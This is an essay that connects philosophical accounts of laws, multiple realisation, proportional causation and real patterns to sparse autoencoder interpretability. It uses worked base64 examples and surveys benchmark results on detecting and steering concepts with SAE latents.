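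If laws can be relative to any vocabulary, then even a very odd one should have them. The extreme case is Lewis's predicate F, which is true of exactly the things in our world. Callender and Cohen accept that "everything is F" is a law relative to F, but it is not a law relative to mass, charge and spin, the properties physicists care about. On their view, F's only fault is that it is of no interest. Schrenk adds that some vocabularies have no laws, because they suit the world so badly that no system is clearly better than the others. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that one can deal with F without either natural properties or relativised laws. If so, F gives no reason to adopt the better best system account, though the argument from the special sciences would remain.

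"Grue" is a more difficult case than F. Suppose that all emeralds are green, including those that nobody will observe until after the year 3000. In the vocabulary of "grue" and "bleen", emeralds observed before 3000 are then grue and the rest are bleen. That description is clumsy, but it doesn't contradict "all emeralds are green". Because best systems contain only truths, the laws of different vocabularies cannot conflict. However, before 3000 nobody knows which sentences are true, so the account faces the worry that Gómez Sánchez raised about Goodman. It gives no reason beyond our interests to extrapolate with "green" rather than "grue".

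A related objection is that the account turns laws into conventions. In 2009, Callender and Cohen combined the account with what they call explosive realism. Backmann and Reutlinger explain this as the view that the world can be divided into kinds in perhaps infinitely many ways, none better by nature than the others. People prefer some divisions because of their senses and interests. Sonsayar (2021), in *Is Relativized BSA Anti-Realist?*, argues that explosive realism introduces practical considerations that cannot be removed, which make the account anti-realist about laws.

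The main reply is that choosing a vocabulary affects which generalisations count as laws, but not whether they are true. Choosing different words does not change how fast rabbits multiply, and an ecologist who denies a law relative to ecology's kinds is mistaken. Schrenk says that nature determines which patterns are visible through a given vocabulary, and that the winning system for each vocabulary exists whether or not anyone has looked for it. But he concedes that nothing is a law in an absolute sense.

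The account therefore supports the weak thesis about purposes, that interests select the question and the facts determine the answer. Choosing a vocabulary is like choosing the contrast in a why-question. But the account doesn't rank the vocabularies themselves, which matters when scientists disagree about which kinds to use, as the followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus did. They could at least have compared how well each theory systematised something both sides accepted, such as the observed positions of the planets.

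### Best for creatures like us

The philosophers Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew proposed a different sort of relativity in 2020. On their account, the best system organises information in the way most useful to creatures like us. They want to explain why scientists' laws cover so many situations that never occur, which would be pointless if a law were only an efficient summary of what actually happens. Their explanation is that people know very little about the situations they will face, so they need laws they can apply to many possible ones.

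*The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) classes both this proposal and the better best system account as "pragmatic" accounts, on which the facts of the world still partly determine the best system. The two differ in what else determines it. Suppose that humans and some other beings both use the vocabulary of ecology. The other beings can remember the size of every population ever, but they cannot calculate exponentials. A huge table of these sizes might be more useful to them than Malthus's law. Both groups have the same laws if laws are relative only to kinds and the standards of ecology stay the same, but they may have different laws if laws are relative to users. Conversely, a human who moves from ecology to physics gets new laws on the better best system account, although her mind has not changed.

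Relativity to users comes closer to the strong thesis about purposes, because users' needs help determine the correct answer to "what are the laws?" But it doesn't make laws relative to each person's purpose. An engineer and an auditor are both creatures like us, so Jaag and Loew's proposal gives no reason to think the laws differ for them.

Usefulness may also not be part of what makes something a law. Short, informative systems are bound to be useful to creatures with limited memory, so simplicity and strength might explain why laws are useful without usefulness being a further requirement.

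Interpretability researchers sometimes rely on the same idea. Ayonrinde and colleagues counted the bits for each latent separately because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. This reason would be weaker for a reader with a better memory, such as a future AI system that checks explanations, and a different dictionary might then be best.

### A dictionary as a vocabulary

No one seems to have published an application of these accounts to SAEs, but the parallel is easy to construct. The latents of a dictionary are the basic kinds, and the candidate laws are generalisations about what makes each latent active and what its activity causes. A generalisation is a law relative to a dictionary if it is in every best system that takes its latents as basic.

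"When the base64 latent is active, more base64 is likely to follow" is a candidate law relative to Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 latents. "When the digit latent is active, another digit is unlikely to follow" is a candidate relative to their dictionary of 4,096 latents, but the smaller dictionary can't express it because it has a single latent for all base64.

The two dictionaries may also give different probabilities for the same event. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of base64 tokens activate a letter latent and 20% a digit latent. The next token starts with a digit 25% of the time after the first and 5% of the time after the second. In the smaller dictionary, the probability of a digit after any base64 token is

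0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%.

After a digit, one dictionary gives 21% and the other 5%. Both are correct, because 21% is the average over all base64 tokens and 5% is the rate for those that activate the digit latent. Someone who knows that the digit latent is active should use the 5%, just as a patient should use an operation's success rate for people her age rather than the rate for everyone. Laws relative to different dictionaries can therefore both be true even when one is a better guide to a particular case.

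People can still be wrong about the laws of a dictionary. If an "algebra" latent activates in place of a "mathematics" latent on some texts, then "the mathematics latent is active on all mathematical texts" is false. The correct law adds "unless the algebra latent is active", which is more informative than a list of the exceptional texts and uses only terms already in the dictionary. Other exceptions may come from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. No latent represents that part, so researchers have to go outside the dictionary to explain these exceptions, just as economists have to go outside economics to explain exceptions caused by earthquakes.

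Generalisations about what latents respond to always need a second vocabulary besides the dictionary of latents. For example, "this latent responds to base64" uses the word "base64", which describes the text and is not an item in the dictionary. Callender and Cohen make the same point about principles that link rabbits to quantum fields, which we can state only in a system that has words for both. An audience's concepts therefore matter much more for these generalisations than for statements about which latents activate or suppress others.

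The conspiracy problem has a counterpart in neural networks that is easier to investigate. The network's weights correspond to the laws of physics, and its input texts correspond to the starting arrangement of the universe. Suppose that whenever a latent for German is active in an early layer, a latent for formal writing is active in a later one. The network may compute the second from the first, or the German texts in the sample may all happen to be formal. A system that summarised only the recorded activations could include this generalisation in either case.

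Researchers can rerun the network with different starting conditions, whereas ecologists have only one universe to study. They can give the network informal German, or suppress the German latent and see whether the later latent stays active. If the facts to summarise include the results of such experiments, a regularity that came only from the choice of texts will no longer hold.

### Kinds that come from a training objective

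Ecologists had the word "rabbit" long before they had Malthus's law, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary of latents during training. Training can shorten the descriptions of activations by changing the dictionary, so sparse descriptions are only weak evidence that the latents will figure in good laws. The effects of activating or suppressing a latent are better evidence, because the usual training objective doesn't depend on what the model does next.

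Scientists also revise their kinds to get better laws, as Gell-Mann did, so the contrast with SAEs is only partial. But scientists do so after their old kinds have failed in many different predictions and explanations, while an ordinary SAE is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers could reduce this difference by dropping latents that have no reliable effects, or by including effects on the model's output in the training objective.

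SAEs also make it harder to dismiss odd kinds just because nobody is interested in them. Callender and Cohen can set F aside because no scientist cares about it, but researchers train SAEs partly to find properties nobody has thought of yet. If they had kept only the latents that already interested them, they would have thrown away the one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. They need some other way to distinguish unfamiliar but useful latents from arbitrary ones, and the obvious candidate is a latent's effects on the model.

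The account does not determine which dictionary to use, because it rules out comparing simplicity across vocabularies. But different dictionaries for the same model, like the theories of Ptolemy and Copernicus, have to account for the same observations. Here those are the model's outputs, and researchers can compare how well each dictionary's laws predict them. The larger base64 dictionary should do better on digits, for example, but perhaps no better on whether more base64 will follow. Somebody has to choose which outputs to predict, but that person's interests do not affect how well each dictionary predicts them.

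## Higher-level properties and the right level of description

A dictionary with separate latents for base64 letters and digits should predict at least as much as one with a single base64 latent, because you can tell from the narrow latents whether the broad one would be active. By the same reasoning, a still finer dictionary would be preferable, and a list of every number in the network would be preferable to any dictionary. Yet scientists keep using coarse descriptions, and not only to save effort. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a coarse property can explain something that its finer details do not, and they have proposed several tests for when it does.

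### Money and Gresham's law

Economists have laws about money, and physicists don't. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used this to attack the view that every science reduces to physics. Suppose that economists have a law that S₁ events bring about S₂ events. On the version of reduction that Fodor attacks, reducing this law takes three steps:

1. Find a physical property P₁ that events have, as a matter of law, exactly when they have S₁.
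2. Find a physical property P₂ that matches S₂ in the same way.
3. Show that it is a law of physics that P₁ events bring about P₂ events.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. To reduce this law to physics, a physicist would need a physical property that covers every monetary exchange. Exchanges can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, but the only physical description that fits them all is a long list joined by "or". Because laws also cover cases that never happen, the list would have to include every possible kind of money. Fodor thinks there is no chance that such a list appears in a law of physics.

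Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. A higher-level property is multiply realised if any one of several different lower-level properties is enough for something to have it. These lower-level properties are its *realisers*. Multiple realisation does not require anything non-physical, since every exchange of money is a physical event.

Fodor argues against the reply that the list, however long, can have its own law. His example starts with two laws: sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction causes heat. So whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate production or heat. That is true, but Fodor denies that it is a law, because he denies that "carbohydrate production or heat" is a real kind of event.

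His account also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Some physical events that realise S₁ may not lead to any event that realises S₂. Economists could remove the exceptions by recognising a different kind of money for every physical form that money takes, but they could then say nothing about money in general. Feature splitting carries a similar risk. If a latent for base64 behaves slightly differently in different contexts, a researcher can enlarge the dictionary until every latent behaves uniformly. The resulting rules have no exceptions, but each may cover very few cases.

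Fodor writes that physics has the classification that best suits its purposes, and that the purposes of science in general may require other classifications. The purpose he mentions is to state whatever true and reliable generalisations there are, so he is not claiming that the right level depends on what people want. He holds that the special sciences exist because of "the way the world is put together", not because particles are hard to see. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor wavers on this point when he defends the view, and sometimes means only that people could not learn the laws of economics by doing physics.

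### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that mental properties have many realisers but argues that this undermines laws about those properties. His example is jade, which people once thought was a single mineral but is in fact two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose that millions of samples of jade have all been green, but that every one of them was jadeite. The samples are strong evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, so "jade is green" is not well confirmed.

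A generalisation is *projectible* if observed cases are evidence about unobserved ones. Kim holds that laws have to be projectible, and that a property whose realisers are too unlike each other cannot appear in a law. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) illustrates the reasoning with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. They all also have "arthritis or lupus". If their recovery were evidence that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus, it would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus.

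Any property can be written as a list of alternatives. Every emerald, for example, is either African or non-African, and "emeralds are green" is still a good law. Kim agrees, and says that the trouble comes from realisers that are unlike each other rather than from the word "or". African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that affect their colour.

He then applies the argument to pain. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This is true because of how human brains work. If Martians feel pain but have very different brains, the human evidence gives little reason to expect the same of them. Kim supports this with the principle that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. If the realisers have different powers, pain is no more a single kind than jade is. There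 can be separate sciences of human pain and reptilian pain, but no science of pain in general.

Interpretability researchers face the same problem whenever they generalise from one model to another. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found Arabic latents in two networks. On Kim's view, an experiment on what the Arabic direction does in one network is evidence about the other only if the two patterns are alike in the respects that matter for the result.

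### Why unlike realisers may behave alike

According to Block, Fodor later replied that the list of possible physical forms is closed for jade but open for pain. Only jadeite or nephrite could be jade, but a silicon creature could be in pain, even if no such creature exists. Block thinks this supports Kim's argument, since an open-ended list seems even less suitable for induction than a closed one.

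Block himself replies that the realisers of interesting properties are less varied than Kim assumes. The laws of nature limit what a thinking thing can be made of and how it can work. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups can think in Disney films but not in the real world. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also push very different systems towards the same solutions. Eyes have evolved more than once, and every eye needs some material that lets light through without destroying the information in it. If evolution linked pain to anxiety in humans because the link was useful, it may have done the same in other creatures. Block expects such systems to be more alike in design than in material, which is why multiple realisation occurs.

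Whether this reply works depends on the case. Block says there are no deep scientific laws of pens, even though designers have made pens alike. Training might likewise make neural networks alike, since two models that learn to predict the same texts benefit from many of the same distinctions. The Arabic latents fit this expectation because they respond to text in much the same way, but they could still affect the output differently.

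The jade example has a limit, because whether a property is projectible depends on what one wants to project. If shoppers cannot tell jadeite from nephrite, a study of what they will pay for jadeite rings is good evidence about nephrite rings, because the price depends on how the stones look and not on their molecules. Likewise, people cannot learn from dollar bills whether coins burn, but they may well learn how people react to inflation. Jade and money support an induction only when the differences between their realisers do not matter to the effect being predicted.

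The broad base64 latent is similar. A researcher who had sampled only letters in base64 would badly overestimate how often one digit follows another. But they could safely conclude that more base64 will follow, if that is equally likely after letters and digits.

### A pigeon and a scarlet target

In *Mental Causation*, a paper from 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and at nothing else. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle and it pecks. Did it peck because the triangle was scarlet, or because it was red? Scarlet is a shade of red, so both descriptions are true of the triangle. Yablo argues that red is the better answer, because causes should be *proportional* to their effects, with neither too much detail nor too little. Two questions about what would have happened settle the case:

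- Would the pigeon have pecked if the triangle had been red but not scarlet? It would, so "scarlet" contains detail that the pecking did not depend on.
- Would it have pecked if the triangle had been coloured but not red? It would not, so "coloured" leaves out something that the pecking did depend on.

The philosopher James Woodward turned the first question into a test that scientists can carry out. They hold the coarse variable fixed, change the finer details and check whether the effect changes. Let f and g be two detailed states that count as the same value of the coarse variable, as scarlet and crimson both count as red. The coarse variable is sufficient for an effect E if, for every such pair,

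P(E | do(f)) = P(E | do(g)).

Here "do(f)" means that someone sets the state to f rather than finding it that way. If scarlet and crimson triangles make the pigeon peck equally often, shade is irrelevant to pecking once we know the triangle is red. The same test can give a different result for a different effect. If the pigeon's heart beats faster for brighter reds, "red" is still the right level for explaining the peck but is too coarse to explain the heart rate.

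Block discusses a similar example from Hilary Putnam. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. The shapes and the rigidity are enough to explain this, whether the material is metal, wood or glass. But if somebody pushes until the board breaks, explaining how it broke requires the finer description of the material.

An explanation with too much detail can still be true. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, point out that explanations at different levels usually complement each other. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, because it is very unlikely that both started it, but a lightning strike and a changing climate can both explain it, one at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. In the same way, "it was scarlet" does not compete with "it was red". Robertson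 and Wilson also warn that new levels of description are easy to produce. Rounding every number to one decimal place gives a coarser description of anything, but usually explains nothing new. A smaller SAE dictionary is likewise a coarser description of a network, and researchers have to show separately that it explains something.

Proportionality can also make causes too coarse. Suppose that the pigeon pecks at red things and also pecks when someone tickles it. It would then have pecked at a triangle that wasn't red if someone had tickled it. By the same reasoning as before, "red" contains unnecessary detail, and the proportional cause is "red or tickled". Hardly anyone would accept this as a better explanation. The jade example suggests requiring that a property support induction. "Red or tickled" does this poorly because, apart from the pecking, people learn nothing about tickling from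 studying red targets. Like Lewis's best systems, proportionality seems to choose well only among properties that already have some unity.

### Base64, letters and digits

Woodward's test can be applied directly to a split latent. Suppose that researchers force a model's base64 latents on or off and record what it predicts next. These figures are invented, and the 25% and 5% are the rates from the earlier comparison of two dictionaries:

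| State that the researchers set | Probability of more base64 | Probability that the next token starts with a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in base64 | 98% | 25% |
| Digit in base64 | 98% | 5% |
| Ordinary word | 1% | 2% |

Switching between letters and digits doesn't change the first effect, the model's prediction of more base64, as long as the text is base64. "It is base64" is therefore proportional to that effect, while "it is a letter in base64" includes detail the effect doesn't depend on. For the second effect, the same switch changes the probability from 25% to 5%, so the broad latent fails the test and explaining the effect requires the narrow ones.

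The narrow latent could still be too narrow. A second digit is improbable because the tokenizer merges adjacent digits. If it does this in all text, the model may assign a low probability to a digit after any lone digit. The proportional cause would then be "a lone digit", which covers some base64 and some ordinary text. Enlarging a dictionary does not always produce a latent for such a property, because the new latents may all be subdivisions of the old ones.

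In this example, the right latent depends on the effect being explained, not on the purpose of the explanation. If an engineer and an auditor both ask why the model expects more base64, the broad latent is proportional for both, because the 98% in the first two rows doesn't depend on what they want. If the auditor then asks about digits, the answer changes because that is a different effect.

In real measurements, the two probabilities in the first column might be 98.2% and 97.9%, in which case the broad latent strictly fails the test. Like other why-questions about models, the question has to specify a precision and a range of inputs, as in "why does the model give more base64 a probability of at least 95% on web pages?" Two people who agree on the precision and the range should get the same answer from the test.

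### Real patterns

Proportionality concerns one effect at a time. Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* asks more generally when a pattern is really in the data and not just in the observer's mind. Dennett was interested in beliefs, which help people predict each other although nobody can point to a separate part of the brain for each belief. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, finds two criteria for a real pattern in Dennett's paper. The first is that the pattern allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The second is that the pattern allows people to predict new cases better than chance.

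Several patterns can meet these criteria in the same data. Suppose that for each of 1,000 tokens in a text, a researcher records a 1 if the model's top prediction was more base64 and a 0 if it was not. Sending this record to someone who already has the text takes 1,000 bits if the researcher lists every entry. It takes fewer if the researcher sends a rule and a list of exceptions:

| Description | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the list of exceptions | Total |
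|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full listing | none | none | none | 1,000 |
| "1 whenever the current token is base64" | 20 | 100 | 464 | 484 |
| A longer rule about where strings end | 350 | 10 | 78 | 428 |

The rule lengths and numbers of exceptions are invented, but the bits needed to specify the exceptions follow from how many there are. For example, there are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 positions from 1,000, so specifying 100 exceptions takes about 464 bits. Both rules save more than half of the bits, so both describe real patterns. Dennett allowed that people may choose between such patterns according to how much error they can tolerate. But the rule with 100 exceptions saves 516 bits even if someone has no use for it.

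The description has to include everything the recipient needs to decode it. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining the brain of someone who doesn't. The mind-reader could combine the brain's responses to particular strings of letters into a complicated pattern of activity that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb. Goedecke compares this to finding the prime numbers in an endless row of zeros by picking out the right positions, where the information is in the method of selection, not the zeros. Counting the method's length as part of the description rules out such patterns, because a list of German verbs is long and saves few bits in describing a brain that does not recognise them.

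### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister argues that Dennett's criteria fail, and that no others would do better. He starts from the fact that any set of data, E, is the sum of any pattern A that one likes and a remainder:

E = A + (E − A).

Scientists routinely use this freedom. Oceanographers extract several patterns from one set of sea-height measurements. They explain a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator by the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, such as a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, by variations in gravity. Smaller patterns include a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Each pattern leaves different variation in the data unexplained, and what counts as noise for one purpose can be useful for another. Astronomers studying starlight ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their data, and Elizabeth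 Griffin later used those marks to study how ozone levels had changed.

McAllister argues against the criterion of prediction on the grounds that any pattern will also be present in new data, with some amount of noise. Calling a pattern unprojectible means that the noise has exceeded some threshold, and the threshold is arbitrary. He also argues against the criterion of short description, because a pattern with a real cause may save few bits if other causes have added a lot of noise. The same pattern might save many bits in an experiment with different noise. He concludes that every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world, because every part of the data must have a cause. In his view, scientists choose which patterns to study according to their interests.

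The sea example supports part of this. James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit the number of real patterns by adding a condition, and McAllister reads it as allowing at most one real pattern per data set. In the table above, that would make the longer rule real and the shorter one unreal. But the bulge at the equator and the hills and valleys have different causes, and there is no reason to think only one of them exists.

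The conclusion that *all* patterns are real is much less convincing. The heights of the sea are the sum of the Eiffel Tower's outline and a remainder, but so is any other list of numbers of the same length, including a phone book. Because this decomposition always works, it provides no evidence that anything in the ocean caused the outline. Some of McAllister's thresholds are also not arbitrary, because it is a matter of fact whether a rule takes fewer bits than a full listing or predicts better than chance. His point about noise is sound, but it shows that one set of data can hide a real cause, which researchers can often discover by collecting more data.

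An SAE's dictionary divides an activation into a reconstruction and an error. Any dictionary does this, even one made of random directions, so the division alone doesn't show that a dictionary has found a real pattern. Researchers also have to show that the dictionary shortens the description or improves predictions. They can rerun the network on new inputs to separate a pattern from the noise around it.

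### Causal abstraction

A pattern may describe recorded activations well without showing what causes what. *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of whether a simple causal model fits a detailed one. Atticus Geiger and colleagues presented it in a 2025 paper as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A map, τ, turns states of the detailed model into values of the simple one. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed model if, for every intervention that τ covers, intervening on the detailed model and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

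For example, a tiny network could have two hidden units, L and D. L is 1 if the current token is a letter in base64 text, D is 1 if it is a digit in base64 text, and both are 0 for an ordinary word. The network outputs a score of 2L + 2D for "more base64" and a score of L for "a digit comes next". The simple model has one variable, C, which is 1 for base64 and 0 otherwise. The map sends both (L, D) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) to C = 1, and (0, 0) to C = 0.

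| L | D | C | Score for "more base64" | Score for "a digit comes next" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A simple model in which the score for "more base64" is 2C passes the test, because setting C to 1 gives a score of 2, and so does setting the hidden units to either of the states that count as C = 1. No simple model that uses only C can pass the test for "a digit comes next", because setting C to 1 has to give one score, but the network gives 1 for a letter and 0 for a digit. To pass the test for both outputs, the simple model needs a variable with three values, for letter, digit and neither.

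With one variable, causal abstraction is Woodward's test in another form, but it also applies to models with several steps. If a researcher claims that a network first determines whether the subject is plural and then selects the verb, the test checks the intermediate step as well as the final word.

In a real network, setting activations to arbitrary numbers may produce states that no text would cause. Researchers therefore often run the network on one input, copy some of its activations, and insert them into a run on another input. They then check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. The tiny network has three types of input and so nine pairs, including pairs of the same type. If researchers copy both hidden units each time, the simple model's prediction is correct for all nine pairs when the description is "more base64". When it is "a digit comes next", the prediction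 is correct for at most six, because it must be wrong either for all three pairs where the copied state is a letter or for all three where it is a digit. Counting correct predictions lets researchers compare descriptions that fit only approximately.

The result still depends on choices about the test. The map above leaves out the state in which L and D are both 1, since no token is both a letter and a digit. If the map included that state and counted it as base64, the score for "more base64" would be 4, and the simple model would fail for that output too. The test also becomes less strict as the limits on the map are loosened, because a complicated enough map can make a description fit a network that doesn't use it.

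### Treating the level as a hypothesis

All these tests assess a description that somebody has already proposed. Researchers often start with the units their method gives them, such as neurons, latents or circuits, and assume that the behaviour is organised in those units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers should first state the behaviour precisely enough to know what an explanation has to cover, then look at the levels next to the one they have chosen. If they find a neuron that responds to some property, they can check whether the property can still be read from the other neurons. If they find a pattern across many neurons, they can check whether a few of those neurons are sufficient for the behaviour.

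The evidence supports describing populations of neurons in some cases and single neurons in others. In one study of the prefrontal cortex that Hu and colleagues cite, a population still carried information about a task after the researchers excluded the neurons that individually responded to it. Anyone who looked only at those selective neurons would have missed this. But in another study, of an artificial network for images, changing single interpretable units affected the network's behaviour.

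Experiments on mice show how an intervention can change which unit an explanation should describe. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, so an explanation of one side alone would leave out the connection between them.

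Interventions can mislead as well. Silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption therefore reflects how the rest of the brain reacts as well as what the region does. In language models, an intervention can instead understate a component's effect. When researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components sometimes partly compensate. A researcher applying Woodward's test might then see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that the head had done nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore advise predicting where and when a change should appear inside the network, as well as its effect on the output.

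They also suggest reconsidering the level of description after working out a mechanism, and checking which parts of the mechanism stay the same in other conditions. In some language models, the steps of a computation remain much the same across training and model size while the components that carry them out change. A description of the steps would then hold for all of these models, unlike a description of the components. This is another case of multiple realisation, and here experiments can answer Kim's worry. If the steps recur in models that researchers did not use to find them, the description is projectible for those models, even if their components differ.

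Hu and colleagues report no new experiments and don't specify how well a level must do before researchers should accept it. They also expect that several levels will sometimes capture different parts of the same mechanism. For base64, researchers could start with the broad latent and look one level down by switching between letters and digits. If the switch leaves predictions of more base64 unchanged but changes predictions of digits, the broad latent still explains the former but not the latter, even if researchers set out to study that latent.

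## How the useful features change with the task

Researchers can test whether the ranking of features depends on the purpose by using the same features for different tasks. They have tried at least four: detecting a named concept, steering a model to write about it, finding concepts that nobody had listed, and tracing how a model computed an output. The experiments mostly use open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, for which trained SAEs are freely available. A feature that works well for one task and badly for another is more useful for the first, but it may not explain the model better for someone who cares about that task, since the two tasks may involve different facts about the model.

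### Detecting a named concept

In the simplest task, a researcher names a concept, such as baseball, and wants to know which texts contain it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for this in two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE latents. A method could learn each concept from 144 texts, half of which contained it. The test texts included near misses that used a related word in another sense.

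The score is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations, scored 0.940. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored 0.942. The SAE latent whose label named the concept scored only 0.695. But when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the 144 texts, the score rose to 0.917. The SAE had a decent detector for most concepts, but choosing a latent by its label often missed it.

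A method that only counts the words in the text, without using anything inside the model, scored 0.914, so success at this task is weak evidence that a feature explains anything about the model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for harder detection tasks on which SAEs might have an advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, asking questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear classifier on those latents alone. They compared this classifier with five standard methods that use the raw activations.

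To make the comparison fair, the study simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. Adding SAE classifiers to the options changed the practitioner's choice on 14 of the 113 datasets and made the average result slightly worse. Adding them didn't help when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers also did no better than ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong.

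Unexpectedly, the SAE's dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active latents per input gave better classifiers. Sparsity makes a description shorter, but here it apparently removed information that the classifiers could have used.

### Steering towards the concept

Steering succeeds if the model writes about the concept and still does what the user asked. Wu and colleagues gave their models ordinary instructions, added a direction to the activations, and had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

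| Method | Detection (guessing scores 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe ranked second of twelve methods at detection and eleventh at steering. Choosing the SAE latent that detects best greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

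A direction that detects a concept perfectly can be a bad direction to steer with. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, x = (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of something unrelated. The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because it subtracts the second coordinate from the first and leaves s. But adding (1, −1) to the activation makes the concept stronger by 2 and the unrelated thing weaker by 1. The direction that changes only the concept is (1, 0).

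Each SAE latent has an encoder direction, used to compute how active the latent is, and a decoder direction, used to reconstruct the model's activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues for treating the decoder direction as the feature, because the encoder direction may partly serve to cancel out other signals.

How well probe directions steer seems to depend on both the model and the task. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two models on three tasks, including making their output less toxic. In Llama-2-7B, probe directions beat differences between averages on all three tasks, but in Gemma-2-2B, probe directions were barely better than no steering on two of them.

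### Latents that follow the input and latents that change the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, traced the poor steering results to the choice of latents. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would favour most if it went straight to the model's final step. They then gave the latent two scores:

- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list.
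- The *output score* measures how likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list when a researcher amplifies the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One latent in an early layer is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it can make the model write fluent sentences about hair.

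In a random sample of latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores.

Selecting latents with high output scores improved steering on AxBench. In Gemma-2-9B, the average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they seem to be comparing their results with the lower figures that Wu and colleagues had published for SAEs. Relative to their own results before selection, the averages are 1.9 and 1.2 times as high. Selection also removes the concepts whose latents score badly, so the remaining concepts may be easier to steer.

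Jørgensen and Hansen found a less sharp division between detecting and steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B whose activity predicted a tag, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. With these pairs, SAE steering came close to the published result for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model, though prompting remained better. They had also required a minimum output score, but dropping that requirement made steering only slightly worse, so latents chosen purely for detection could steer well.

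Two differences may explain why the same approach failed in AxBench. Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best. They also measured detection differently, with a score that heavily penalises false alarms:

F = 2T / (2T + 999A + M)

Here T is the share of posts with the tag that the latent catches, M is the share it misses, and A is the share of other posts on which it is wrongly active. Consider two invented latents that are simply on or off for each post:

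| | Caught (T) | False alarms (A) | AxBench's detection score | Score F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious latent | 60% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Eager latent | 99% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The latent that catches every mention of baseball is better by AxBench's measure and much worse by the other measure. A latent that is active only on baseball may well be a cleaner direction for steering, so the apparent conflict between detection and steering may partly be a conflict between two measures of detection.

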